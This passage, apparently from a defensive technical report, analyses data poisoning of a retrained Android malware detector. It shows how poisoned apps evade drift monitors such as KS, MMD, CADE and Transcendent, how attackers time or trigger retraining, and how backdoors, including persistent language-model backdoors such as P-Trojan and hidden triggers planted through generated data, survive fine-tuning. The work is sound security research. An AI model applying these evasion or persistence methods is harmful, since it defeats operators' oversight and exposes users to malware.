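The planning figure for an operator who fine-tunes on the newest batch alone was 30 poisoned apps. If poisoned apps make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the batch and the rest still follows $F$, the new distribution is $(1 - \varepsilon)F + \varepsilon G$, where $G$ is the distribution among the poisoned apps. This differs from $F$ by $\varepsilon|G - F|$, which can't exceed $\varepsilon$. So 30 apps in 10,000 can move the distribution of any feature by at most 0.003, less than a sixth of the threshold. To bring the threshold down to 0.003, the operator would need about 411,000 apps, or 41 months of batches, on each side of the comparison.

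The KS test suits features with many possible values, such as file size. For the detector's yes-or-no features, it is better to compare the shares of apps that have the feature. If these are $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_2$, and $\hat p$ is the share in both batches together, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{\hat p_2 - \hat p_1}{\sqrt{\hat p(1 - \hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

If no app in February had the trigger feature and 30 apps in March do, $z$ is about 5.5. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in ten million tests, so this test easily detects the same poison that the KS test can't.

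The operator doesn't know which feature to test, so has to test all 10,000. At the 5% level, chance alone would cause up to 500 alarms a month. To keep the risk of any false alarm at 5%, the operator must raise the threshold to a $z$ of about 4.6. For a feature that was absent before, $z$ is roughly the square root of the number of apps that now have it, so it takes 21 apps to reach this threshold. An attacker who spreads 100 poisoned apps over ten months adds only ten a month and stays below it.

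A bigger problem is that the test can't distinguish a trigger from a new library that honest developers adopt. If 30 of them adopt an advertising library in March, the features it adds get the same $z$ of 5.5, and a popular library would score far higher.

An attacker can also avoid new features. The Jigsaw Puzzle attack built its triggers from code in other harmless apps. Suppose one trigger feature already appears in 20% of apps. Thirty poisoned apps raise this to 20.24%, which gives a $z$ of about 0.4. Only the combination of features is unusual. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) points out that feature-by-feature KS tests ignore changes in how features occur together. Testing all pairs would take about 50 million tests and raise the threshold for $z$ to 6.1. Thirty apps that share a completely new pair of features would then go undetected, and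 triggers have many more than two features.

Rules of thumb do no better. Solozobov notes that financial companies often use the population stability index, with 0.2 as the sign of a significant shift, although that threshold lacks theoretical grounding. If a share $p_j$ of the old data and $q_j$ of the new data falls into group $j$, the index is

$$\sum_j (q_j - p_j)\ln\frac{q_j}{p_j}$$

If thirty poisoned apps raise the share of apps in the batch that have a rare feature from 0.1% to 0.4%, the index is about 0.004, a fiftieth of the threshold.

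### Comparing all the features together

Other tests measure the distance between whole distributions, so they do take combinations into account. A common one is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Berruz Chungata and colleagues used as one of their three drift detectors. It relies on a similarity function such as $k(x, y) = e^{-\|x - y\|^2/\sigma}$, which is 1 for two identical apps and close to 0 for very different ones. If $x$ and $x'$ are random apps from the old data and $y$ and $y'$ are random apps from the new data, then

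$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x, x') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x, y) + \mathbb{E}\,k(y, y')$$

The result is zero if the two distributions are the same. To find out how large it gets by chance, the operator shuffles the apps between the two batches many times and recalculates it each time.

This test is even less likely to detect a small amount of poison. If poison makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of the batch, $\text{MMD}^2$ is only $\varepsilon^2$ times what it would be for a batch made entirely of poison. For 30 poisoned apps in 10,000, that factor is nine millionths. The normal differences between one month's apps and the next would almost certainly hide such a small effect.

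Hinder and colleagues show that a detector can miss drift even with a perfect distance measure, because of the periods it compares. Most detectors compare two windows of time. Suppose a share $f(t)$ of the data at time $t$ comes from a second source. A detector with neighbouring windows of length $l$ compares the average of $f$ in each. If $f$ repeats every $l$, the averages always match and the detector finds nothing, however much the data change inside each window. If the reference window is fixed at the start, the attacker also has to keep the average of $f$ in later windows equal to its average in the first.

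Their experiments agreed with the theory in all but one case. In a stream that repeated itself every 100 points, a test comparing neighbouring windows of 100 points raised no alarm. The smallest p-value in each stream was typically between 0.27 and 0.39, when a correct test would have given about zero. A test with a fixed reference window of 100 points also missed the drift, but one with a window of 150 points detected it every time. Hinder and colleagues also proved that a group of detectors misses only the drift that every detector in the group misses, so running tests with different window lengths is an easy way to improve detection. They add that such hidden drift may be numerically unstable. An attacker who controls a few dozen apps a month also can't shape the whole stream.

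The operator in the example has a simpler version of the same problem. Comparing whole monthly batches hides changes within the month. If the attacker uploads all 30 apps on one day, they make up 9% of that day's roughly 333 apps, and daily counts might show the jump. Uploading one app a day avoids that jump. If the attacker adds poison at a steady rate, comparing each month with the last won't reveal it either, as in the slow attacks described earlier. Comparing with a much older batch can reveal the poison, but the difference will also include every legitimate change since then.

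### Scoring one app at a time

A few poisoned apps among thousands of clean ones have little effect on a test of the whole batch. Researchers have also built monitors that score each app separately, including CADE and Transcendent, which come from malware research.

Yang, Guo and colleagues, in *CADE* (2021), train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each app's feature list into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the list from them. In their Android tests, it compressed 1,340 features into seven numbers. The training minimises the average of

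$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\left[(1 - y_{ij})\,d_{ij}^2 + y_{ij}\max(0,\, m - d_{ij})^2\right]$$

The first term is the error in rebuilding app $x$. The second term compares pairs of apps, and $\lambda$ is its weight. For each pair, $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the apps' compressed versions, and $y_{ij}$ is 0 if they belong to the same class and 1 if they don't. This term pulls apps of the same class together and pushes apps of different classes at least $m$ apart.

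To score a new app, CADE measures its distance $d_i$ from the centre of each class $i$ and calculates

$$A_i = \frac{|d_i - \tilde{d}_i|}{\text{MAD}_i}$$

Here $\tilde{d}_i$ is the median distance for training apps in that class, and $\text{MAD}_i$ measures how much those distances usually vary. If $A_i$ is above 3.5 for every class, the app counts as drifting.

In the main test, the researchers left one of eight Android malware families out of the training data and looked for it among later samples. CADE's average F1 score was 0.96, compared with 0.80 for Transcend, the predecessor of Transcendent. A trial on a security company's Windows malware, with 160 families absent from CADE's training data, gave 0.95. These are good results for finding new malware families, but the tests didn't include harmless apps with a few dozen extra features, which differ much less from the training data than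 a new family does.

Transcendent, by Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending Transcend*, starts from any measure $\alpha$ of how badly an app fits a class. It then calculates the share of training apps in that class that fit at least as badly as the new app:

$$p = \frac{|\{\alpha \in S : \alpha \geq \alpha^*\}|}{|S|}$$

where $\alpha^*$ is the new app's score and $S$ contains the scores of the training apps. If 320 of 1,000 benign apps fit their class no better than the new app does, its $p$ for "benign" is 0.32. When the detector predicts "benign", this number is the app's credibility. Its confidence is 1 minus the highest $p$ for any other class, so an app with a $p$ of 0.08 for "malicious" has a confidence of 0.92. Barbero and colleagues recommend quarantining apps with poor scores until an expert can examine them, rather than trusting the prediction.

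Scores of this kind always flag some normal apps. If the operator quarantined every app with a credibility below 0.05, that would include about 5% of apps, or 500 a month, even without drift. Analysts who can review 2,400 apps a month could manage that. But they would be checking whether each app is malicious, so they would miss the torch app, which isn't malicious.

For each drifting app, CADE also looks for the few features that moved the app away from its nearest class. In a test on one malware family, replacing those features cut the average distance to the centre of the nearest class from 5.36 to 0.07. An operator could group the flagged apps by these features, so that an analyst could review 30 apps flagged for the same reason as one case. The shared features might still come from a new advertising library rather than from poisoning.

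### When the monitor selects the poison

Some operators also use drift scores to choose training data, because the current model is most likely to misclassify the most unusual apps. This can help an attacker, who needs fewer poisoned apps to affect a small selection than a whole batch.

Yang, Lie and Papernot tested such a pipeline in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, published in August 2026. They appear to be the first to attack a malware detector and its drift monitor together. In their study, a neural network classifies programs, and either CADE or Transcendent ranks them by drift. Analysts inspect the 500 most drifted programs from a later month and block any malware they find. The operator then adds the most drifted programs to the original training set and retrains both the classifier and the monitor from scratch.

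The attacker can upload only harmless programs with correct labels and knows a random 10% of the original training data. The attacker uses this data to train substitute models, then uses those models to design one trigger for all malware. The attack succeeds on a malicious program if the classifier labels it "benign" and the monitor doesn't rank it among the 500 most drifted programs.

These goals conflict because the harmless poisoned programs have to look unusual enough for the operator to select them for training, while later malware with the same trigger has to look ordinary enough that an analyst won't inspect it. Retraining the monitor could solve this for the attacker, because the new monitor learns that programs with the trigger are a normal part of the benign class.

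The classifier was easy to backdoor. On Windows programs, 100 poisoned samples, less than half a percent of the whole training set, made all the triggered malware pass as benign. On Android apps, 500 samples made 99.98% of it pass. Adding more poison made no real difference to the attack on the classifier, but it could make the attack on the monitor less successful. Yang, Lie and Papernot found this drop for both CADE and the version of Transcendent that uses CADE's autoencoder.

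Their explanation is that the autoencoder has to rebuild every poisoned program from a few numbers, so it must keep them apart. There is little room near the centre of the benign class, and with enough poison the autoencoder moves programs with the trigger further out, where they look more drifted. The table shows the average distance of triggered malware from the benign centre after retraining with the least and the most poison (100 and 1,000 samples for Windows, 500 and 4,000 for Android).

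| Data | CADE's autoencoder | Trigger designed on a substitute classifier | Trigger designed on a substitute autoencoder of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | Small | 1.77 to 1.67 | 1.15 to 2.33 |
| Windows | Large | 0.17 to 0.14 | 0.23 to 0.15 |
| Android | Small | 1.03 to 0.87 | 1.88 to 1.98 |
| Android | Large | 0.79 to 0.89 | 1.72 to 2.35 |

Distances are comparable only within a row. The effect is clear in the first row, where extra poison doubles the distance from the benign centre for malware carrying a trigger designed on an autoencoder. But in four of the eight cases, extra poison moved the triggered malware closer to the benign centre, which is what the attacker wants. This happened with both kinds of trigger for the large autoencoder on Windows data, perhaps because a bigger network has more capacity to learn the poison. Operators therefore can't count on excess poison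 to expose an attack.

Transcendent has a different weakness. It measures how far a program lies from the boundary between the classes, so a program unlike anything in the training data can still get a good score if it is far over on the benign side. In evasion tests without poisoning, large triggers designed on a classifier therefore worked better against Transcendent than those designed on an autoencoder. The attacks succeeded much more often when Transcendent used the classifier's own last layer instead of a separately trained autoencoder. It is therefore safer to build the monitor on a different model from the one it monitors, since an input that the classifier gets wrong will otherwise tend to get past the monitor too.

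The study has two important limits. To isolate the effect of poison, the researchers added only poisoned samples in the retraining round, whereas a real selection would also contain many unpoisoned apps. The Android triggers in the table switched on 500 features, but the average harmless app in the Jigsaw Puzzle data had only about 50.

Most of these triggers already worked before any poisoning. The 500-feature trigger got 98.9% of Android malware past a clean classifier, and poisoning raised that by only about one percentage point, to 99.98%. The effect of poisoning is clearer with smaller triggers. With 50 features, the success rate rose from 72% to 88% after the researchers added 4,000 poisoned apps, far more than the Jigsaw Puzzle attack used.

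Even so, the basic weakness doesn't depend on these details. An operator who trains on whatever looks most unusual lets uploaders influence the selection.

### Using noise to tell poison from drift

The monitors described so far were built to detect drift, and their scores don't distinguish it from poison. Yudin and colleagues made an early direct attempt to tell the two apart. They reasoned that a backdoored model's decision about a triggered input depends on the trigger, so damaging the trigger should change the output sharply. A drifted input has no trigger, so damaging it should change the output less.

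Their method replaces some of an input's most important features with values from random samples of another class. It repeats this many times and averages the model's raw score for "malicious". If $\bar{s}_M$ is the average after replacing $M$ features and $\bar{s}_0$ is the score without noise, the change is

$$100 \times \left|\frac{\bar{s}_M - \bar{s}_0}{\bar{s}_0}\right|$$

percent. One drawback of dividing by $\bar{s}_0$ is that an input with a raw score near zero can show a huge change for no interesting reason.

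The main test used network traffic from ordinary applications and from botnets (groups of hijacked computers). The researchers poisoned 5% of the benign training samples and left one application out of training to represent drift. With Gmail left out and 100 features replaced, the output changed by about 225% for poisoned samples, 150% for Gmail and between 25% and 75% for other clean traffic.

The separation was weaker when they left out Tinba, a botnet, instead. Poisoned samples still stood out, but drifted samples looked the same as clean ones. This matters less to an operator who mainly wants to find poison. The choice of threshold is more worrying, because the best results came with a threshold of about 140% to 160%, and the average for Gmail was about 150%. An operator would probably reject many harmless Gmail samples as poisoned.

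A further test on 152,188 Android apps is closer to the running example. Poisoned apps again changed most and drifted apps second most. Poison made up 2% of the whole training set, 20 times the rate in the Jigsaw Puzzle attack. The drifted apps were all malware from rare families, so the test didn't cover the case that matters most here, a harmless app with a new library.

Yudin and colleagues also tested DUBIOUS, an earlier poison detector from the same research group that does not account for drift. It compares an input's reaction to noise with the reactions of known clean samples. On familiar traffic, it caught 96% of the poisoned samples but had an overall error rate of 32%, mostly from false alarms. On the left-out Gmail traffic, the error rate rose to 72%, worse than chance. An operator who retrains because of drift would be using such a detector in the conditions where it fails.

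All these noise tests assume that the model has already learned the trigger. Before a retraining round, the current detector has not learned a new trigger, so damaging that trigger has no special effect. The operator would first have to train a candidate version on the suspect batch and then use that version for the test.

Even then, the method may not find the torch app. It works best on malware with a trigger, because the model's answer can flip from "benign" to "malicious" once the trigger is removed. A harmless app is still harmless without its trigger, so the answer is much less likely to flip. The method therefore looks more useful for checking apps that a released detector is scanning than for removing clean-label poison from a training batch.

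### Retraining only when the data drift

Some operators could retrain only when a monitor detects drift, instead of every month. This saves computing time and might seem safer, since an attacker has fewer retraining rounds to exploit.

Mishra and Stamp (2025), in *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware*, trained about 40% fewer models this way than by retraining on every batch, and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on average. Berruz Chungata and colleagues used a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of the samples in one batch. For each later batch, they calculated the ratio of samples outside the boundary to those inside, and retrained if the ratio had changed by more than a set amount.

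| Neural network in the study by Berruz Chungata and colleagues | Average accuracy | Models trained, compared with retraining on every batch |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 82.5% | Only the first |
| Retrained when the one-class monitor detected drift | 94.9% | About 65% fewer |
| Retrained when MMD detected drift | 93.8% | About 69% fewer |
| Retrained on every batch | 96.7% | All |

The researchers tuned the models' settings on the test data and describe the results as an upper bound, so a real system would do worse. The study also did not include an attacker.

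For the Android operator, 65% fewer rounds would mean about four a year instead of twelve. If each round had a 5% chance of letting a poisoned batch through, the yearly risk would fall from 46% to about 19%. This estimate is too optimistic if the operator trains on everything collected since the last round, because attackers can then still poison the data all year, and each round takes in about three months of uploads instead of one.

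An attacker may also be able to trigger a round of retraining. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes attackers who inject false drift while the data are stable, which causes a false alarm and makes the system adapt needlessly. The paper also describes how poison can arrive during real drift and be mistaken for useful examples of something new, using up the few labels the operator can obtain.

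The number of apps an attacker needs to trigger retraining depends on the monitor. Suppose the one-class boundary normally leaves 1,000 of the operator's 10,000 apps outside, a ratio of 0.11 to the 9,000 inside. If a change of 0.1 in that ratio triggers retraining, the attacker has to add about 900 unusual apps, which takes 180 accounts under a cap of five apps each. At the lowest threshold in the study, 0.01, 90 apps would be enough. With the study's batches of 50 and the higher threshold, five apps are enough. A monitor that tests each feature separately is also easy to set off, because 21 harmless apps with the same new feature will do it.

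Triggering a retraining round through the one-class monitor can therefore take far more apps than planting the backdoor, so most attackers should wait for real drift. But if a sensitive monitor starts retraining automatically, an attacker can choose the date. Drift-triggered retraining then loses its main security advantage over a fixed schedule, which is that outsiders can't easily predict the next round.

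### What to do after an alarm

An operator can learn from an alarm that the data have changed, but not why. Suppose, for illustration, that one batch in 100 contains poison, and a monitor raises an alarm for 80% of poisoned batches and 20% of clean ones. Only about 4% of its alarms would come from poisoned batches. The share would be even smaller for the monitors above, which would probably catch far fewer than 80% of poisoned batches.

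Discarding every batch that caused an alarm would mostly throw away new data that the detector needs. Retraining on those batches automatically would be worse, because in this example they are four times as likely as an average batch to contain poison. An alarm justifies holding the batch until someone has inspected it, while the current version stays in use. If the detector loses about 0.6 points of accuracy a month, as the *Moirae* tests suggested, a delay of a few days would reduce accuracy very little.

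The inspection should start with the features that caused the alarm and the apps that share them. Thirty apps are less than half a day's work for a team that reviews 80 a day. Checking them one by one for malware would only confirm that they are harmless, so the analyst has to examine them as a group. A real software library usually has a publisher and documentation, and it reaches the batch through many unrelated developers. Malware authors often copy popular apps, so the library's features will probably appear in some malicious apps too. Shared features are more suspicious if they have no obvious source, appear only in harmless apps and come from accounts opened at about the same time. The provenance record contains most of this information.

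A patient attacker could imitate some of these signs, so the analyst won't always reach a firm answer. In that case, the operator can leave out the 30 apps and train on the other 9,970. This does almost no harm if the apps were benign, and it removes the poison that the analyst found if they weren't. A team that retrains every few hours, as Cursor does, has no time for an analyst to examine each alarm before retraining. It could automatically set aside the flagged group and keep it out of training until someone has reviewed it.

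## Choosing how to retrain, and what that does to a backdoor already learned

Some poisoned apps will probably get past both the admission rules and the drift monitor, and the detector may learn a backdoor from them. Depending on how the operator retrains, the next version may lose the backdoor, inherit it or learn it again from the same apps.

### Four ways to build the next version

The Android operator can train each version from scratch, either on everything collected so far or on a sliding window of the most recent batches. It can also fine-tune last month's model on the newest batch. When fine-tuning, it can use replay, which mixes in stored older apps so that the model stays accurate on them.

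| Method | How long a poisoned app stays in the training data | How long the backdoor can stay in the model | Apps in one pass through the data, summed over twelve rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch on everything | Until someone removes it | As long as the apps stay, because each version learns it again | 1,860,000 |
| From scratch on the last three batches | Three rounds | The same three rounds | 360,000 |
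| Fine-tuning on the newest batch | One round | Unknown, because each version inherits the last one's weights | 120,000 |
| Fine-tuning with 10,000 replayed apps | One round, or longer if the app enters the replay store | Unknown, but probably longer than without replay | 240,000 |

The first two rows are deductions, as there appears to be no study of whether a backdoor persists under either method. A model that starts from random weights inherits nothing from the previous version, so it can only learn a backdoor from its own training data. An old backdoor could still return if the operator used last month's model to label new apps, since that model would label malware as "benign" if it contained the trigger.

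Fine-tuning takes less computation than the table suggests because it also takes fewer passes through the data. In *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023) trained an image classifier with 80 passes and updated it with only five each time. With those settings, training from scratch on 100,000 apps would take 160 times as much computation as fine-tuning on 10,000.

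A detector that reads feature lists is small enough for its operator to retrain from scratch, but this is often too expensive for much larger models. *Perturb and Recover* (2026) rules it out for that reason with CLIP, a model that links pictures and text, and instead removes backdoors by fine-tuning on a small clean dataset. A compromise is to start each round from the same base checkpoint and fine-tune it on the recent batches. A backdoor from an old batch then disappears when that batch leaves the window, but a backdoor in the base checkpoint returns every round.

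### How quickly clean updates erased backdoors from image classifiers

Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (not the group that attacked Android detectors) seem to have done the first systematic study of backdoor persistence. They used two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They trained a first model on half of the training images and then fine-tuned it 15 times on new ones.

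The experiments imitated drift by turning the digits four degrees further before each update or shifting the colours of the photographs. Without updates, a model's accuracy fell from 99% to 46% on the digits and from 92% to 74% on the photographs.

The attacker poisoned 10% of the data only once, in either the first training set or the first update. The researchers tried three triggers: a small patch, a faint overlaid picture and a barely visible warping of the image. They measured persistence as the number of later updates during which the attack success rate stayed above 50%, up to a maximum of 14.

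All the backdoors faded, and those planted during an update usually disappeared sooner than those planted in the first training. Backdoors also faded faster when drift was larger or their triggers were less visible. Raising the poison rate made backdoors last longer only up to a point, after which persistence fell and eventually reached zero.

The 50% threshold makes these results look somewhat better than they are. A backdoor that still works 45% of the time counts as gone, but it would still be useful to a malware author. Scanning tools also have trouble finding these weakened backdoors.

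The most useful result came from varying the learning rate within each update. A constant rate of 0.5, fifty times the usual setting, removed the backdoors but cut accuracy on the photographs from 92% to 60%. When the researchers instead let the rate rise to 0.5 and fall back to zero during each update, a single clean update removed the backdoor in most cases, and accuracy after 15 updates was still 99% on the digits and 91% on the photographs. This adds almost no computation. Training for 20 passes instead of five took four times as much computation and helped far less.

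### What the theorem assumes

Li, Bhagoji and colleagues also proved that enough fine-tuning on clean data removes a backdoor under certain conditions. If $\alpha$ is the poison rate in the data that planted it, the model gets within a distance $\epsilon$ of the clean model after

$$\frac{\alpha\gamma_p}{\epsilon\left(\alpha\sigma_p + (1-\alpha)\sigma_b\right)}$$

steps. Here $\sigma_b$ and $\sigma_p$ are the least curvature of the training loss on clean and poisoned data, and $\gamma_p$ is the greatest curvature on poisoned data. If $\sigma_b$ and $\sigma_p$ are equal, ten times the poison takes ten times as many steps to remove.

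The proof assumes that the loss is strongly convex, meaning it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Training on clean data then leads to the same model wherever it starts. A neural network's loss has many low points, and retraining a backdoored model may end at one that keeps the backdoor. The proof also assumes that the new data come from the same distribution as the original data and that the attacker poisons only once.

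The theorem predicts that a higher poison rate always makes the backdoor take longer to erase, but in the experiments, persistence fell once the poison rate passed a certain point. The researchers suggest that neural networks follow a more complicated rule.

The assumption of a single attack matters most for scheduled retraining, because if an attacker can poison enough of every batch, the backdoor never has to survive a clean update. When the researchers poisoned two or five updates in a row and then stopped, the backdoor usually lasted longer than after one poisoned update, though not with every trigger and dataset. With the rising and falling learning rate, it still disappeared at the first clean update. That schedule can make a backdoor disappear sooner after an attack ends, but it offers little protection while poisoned apps keep arriving.

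### Why a malware detector may forget more slowly

These results may not carry over to the Android detector. Consider a simple linear version that adds up a weight $w_j$ for each feature an app has. Let $x_j$ be 1 if the app has feature $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, $\hat p$ the predicted probability of malware, and $y$ the label, with 1 for "malicious". With the standard logistic loss and learning rate $\eta$, training on one app changes the weight by

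$$\Delta w_j = -\eta(\hat p - y)x_j$$

If the app lacks the feature, $x_j$ is zero and the weight doesn't change. The trigger's weights therefore stay the same however many clean apps without its features the operator adds. In a photograph, by contrast, every pixel has a value, so training on clean images keeps changing the weights that respond to a patch.

Only weight decay, which routinely shrinks all weights during training, would weaken such a trigger. With the image study's settings, five passes through 10,000 apps would shrink the trigger's weights by about 0.5%. With the rising and falling learning rate, they would shrink by about 12%, so halving them would take five or six monthly updates.

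In a neural network, this argument is exact only for the first layer, and changes in later layers could still break the backdoor. The Jigsaw Puzzle triggers also use features that occur in other harmless apps, so clean updates would change some of their weights, though not necessarily in the direction that weakens the trigger. Until someone tests this on a real detector, operators shouldn't assume that one clean update is enough to remove the backdoor.

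### Backdoors designed to outlast updates

Later attackers designed their backdoors to survive retraining. Much of this work belongs to continual learning, the study of models that learn tasks one after another, each typically with new data and often new classes.

*Amnesia* (Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani, 2026) summarises two attacks from *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (Guo and colleagues, 2025). In the Blind Task Backdoor, the attacker interferes with every task and manipulates the training loss, which requires access to the training process as well as the data. In the Latent Task Backdoor, the attacker needs access to only one task, and the backdoor lies dormant until the class it targets appears. About 4% of the data was poisoned.

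P-Trojan, from Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, works on language models. Its attacker publishes a backdoored model for others to download and has no influence on what they do with it. The method relies on gradients, which show how the loss changes as the model changes. If $g_c$ is the gradient for the ordinary task and $g_b$ the gradient for the backdoor, one small training step on clean data changes the backdoor's loss by roughly

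$$-\eta\, g_b \cdot g_c = -\eta\,\|g_b\|\,\|g_c\|\cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between them. If the gradients point in similar directions, the cosine is positive and clean training strengthens the backdoor. The attacker therefore searches for trigger words that make the angle small. To save computation, the search uses gradients at the model's last layer rather than for all its weights.

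Cui and colleagues planted a backdoor that made three small models refuse to answer. They then fine-tuned the models on clean examples of the original task, which was to judge whether film reviews were positive, and after that on programming and mathematics. The table gives attack success rates for the largest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

| Attack | At release | After clean examples of the original task | After the new tasks, with replay |
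|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger of rare words | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Trigger tuned only for immediate success | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| Direct editing of the weights | 53% | 54% | 52% |
| P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |

P-Trojan kept at least 99% of its initial success on all three models. According to the paper's introduction, other methods lose 50% to 70% of their effectiveness, but in the paper's own results the losses range from none to total. The experiments used two rounds of fine-tuning, far fewer than a product might go through in a year. The backdoored model in the table solved only 41% of the mathematics problems, compared with 59% for a clean model trained the same way, so a careful tester might have noticed something wrong.

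In *BadGCL*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested much longer sequences. Their models classify items in a network of links, such as papers that cite one another, and the trigger is a small group of extra linked items. The attacker controls the training and poisons a small share of the data, but only in the first task. Like P-Trojan, the attack aligns the backdoor's gradient with that of the clean task. It also keeps the trigger's effect stable as information passes along the links.

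After 35 tasks on one dataset, the attack succeeded 99.5% of the time, and the model's accuracy was 92.5%, compared with 92.8% without poison. P-Trojan succeeded 89.4% of the time, the Latent Task Backdoor 83.2%, and older attacks on such networks between 50% and 55%. The researchers had to adapt P-Trojan and the Latent Task Backdoor to a new kind of data, so the comparison may understate how well those two attacks work. In a harder test on the same dataset, where the model had to choose among all the classes seen so far, the success rates of the Latent Task Backdoor and the older attacks fell to about 3%.

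| Attack | When the attacker acts | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Image backdoors tested by Li, Bhagoji and colleagues | Before release or during the first update | Part of the training data, with its labels |
| Blind Task Backdoor | In every task, including during maintenance | Training data and training loss |
| Latent Task Backdoor | In one task | Training in that task |
| P-Trojan | Before release | The whole model |
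| BadGCL | In the first task, normally before release | Training data and the training process |

P-Trojan and BadGCL therefore mainly threaten operators who build on someone else's checkpoint. The attacker with the torch app can only upload examples and can't control the detector's training. They might still design an aligned trigger on a substitute model, but neither paper tests whether the trigger would survive in a model the attacker didn't train.

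### Why measures against forgetting also preserve backdoors

A model that learns only from new data tends to lose older skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Most remedies limit how much an update can change what the model already does, and that limit applies to a backdoor as well as to useful behaviour.

One common remedy, regularisation, adds a penalty for moving away from the previous model. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, choose the new model's weights $w_t$ as the values of $w$ that make this sum smallest:

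$$L_t(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(w - w_{t-1})^{\top} H_t\,(w - w_{t-1})$$

Here $L_t(w)$ is the average loss on the new batch, and $w_{t-1}$ is the previous model's weights. The second term is the penalty, and the matrix $H_t$ sets how strongly it penalizes changes to each weight. If the backdoor depends on heavily protected weights, clean data can hardly remove it. Other methods freeze old parts of the model completely and add new parts for each task. A backdoor in a frozen part stays until someone removes that part.

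Replay can preserve a backdoor even if every stored example is clean. When Cui and colleagues trained their largest model on the new tasks without replaying film reviews, P-Trojan's success rate fell to 67%. It was 100% when they mixed in clean reviews, and freezing part of the model had the same effect. Replaying the reviews preserved the model's original skill, and the attacker had tied the backdoor to that skill. The 99% figure usually quoted for P-Trojan therefore depends partly on replay.

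Replay can also bring back the poison itself. Suppose an operator's archive of 100,000 apps contains 100 poisoned ones, and each monthly update replays a new random tenth of the archive. Each update then includes about ten poisoned apps, and after ten months the model has trained on about 65 different ones. An operator who chose fine-tuning so that old poison would drop out after one round would lose that protection.

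An attacker can also target the choice of which examples to replay. Sharshar and colleagues showed that an insider who controls only this choice can make a model forget old tasks while keeping the mix of classes close enough to normal to pass most audits. This attack lowers accuracy and plants no backdoor, but it is a reason to log which examples each update replays.

### When clean data makes the poison stronger

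An operator with a suspect batch can't rely on mixing in plenty of clean old data to weaken any poison. Souly and colleagues found that adding clean examples hardly helps, and Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which it makes the backdoor much stronger.

In the main experiment, a language model instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, for a user called Michael. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, a newly trained copy answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and not at all for other names. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists without the ordinary ones produced German in at most 4% of answers, so more training doesn't explain the difference.

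A simpler experiment with handwritten digits helps to explain why. The researchers put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". They also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The model misread those other digits only 9.8% of the time when they carried the patch, because it could fit the training data by treating the shapes of 0 to 4 as sevens and ignoring the patch. The researchers then added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch. Shape could no longer account for the wrong labels, so the model learned to rely on the patch, and the misreading rate rose to 60.5%.

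Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression model, and a small example gives the idea. Suppose a model's tendency to show the unwanted behaviour is $3a + b$ when both the task and the trigger are present, where $a$ is the weight on the task and $b$ the weight on the trigger. The task counts three times as much because it makes up more of the input. The poisoned examples require

$$3a + b = 1$$

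Training biased toward small weights gives $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$, so the trigger has little effect outside this task. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger also require $3a = 0$, so $b$ has to be 1 and the trigger works everywhere.

This effect was strongest when the clean examples closely matched the poisoned ones but lacked the trigger and the unwanted behaviour. Unrelated instructions weakened the backdoor. The effect also required enough poisoned examples. In an experiment with old-fashioned bird names, 600 poisoned examples produced a strong backdoor in one model after the researchers added clean data, but 100 produced almost none.

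*Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes an attack that seems to depend on the share of poisoned examples rather than the number. Training on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as training on 4,000 and 6,000. But this comparison doesn't rule out that the number matters, since the result would be the same if 2,000 poisoned examples were already enough.

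Replayed apps are clean examples of the same task, but the dilution result does not by itself rule out replay for the Android detector, because the danger depends on how the attacker labels the poison. If the poison is malware with a trigger and the false label "benign", correctly labelled old malware supplies the contrast that strengthens the backdoor. The torch app, however, is correctly labelled "benign". Harmless apps without the trigger have the same label, so replaying them does not teach the model to associate the trigger with that label.

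A monthly batch also contains thousands of ordinary apps, which provide most of the contrast before any old data is replayed. The risk is greater for an operator who fine-tunes on a small selection that is mostly poison and then adds old data. Clarke and colleagues mixed everything into a single fine-tuning run in these experiments, so the effect of later clean updates is still unclear.

The result matters most for examining suspect data. If a drift monitor flags 30 apps, training a trial model on those apps alone could make them look harmless even if they would plant a backdoor in the full batch. The trial has to mix them with ordinary apps. The operator also shouldn't release a suspect batch assuming that old data will dilute it.

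### Guarantees and defences for models that keep learning

Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, give another reason to be careful with sequential updates. They corrupted the images in one task, for example by blurring them, and used learning methods that store no old examples. The damage spread to tasks learned before and after the poisoned one. When the model trained on all the data together, the same corruption left the other classes unaffected. The attack used no trigger, so the results are better evidence about general damage to accuracy than about backdoors.

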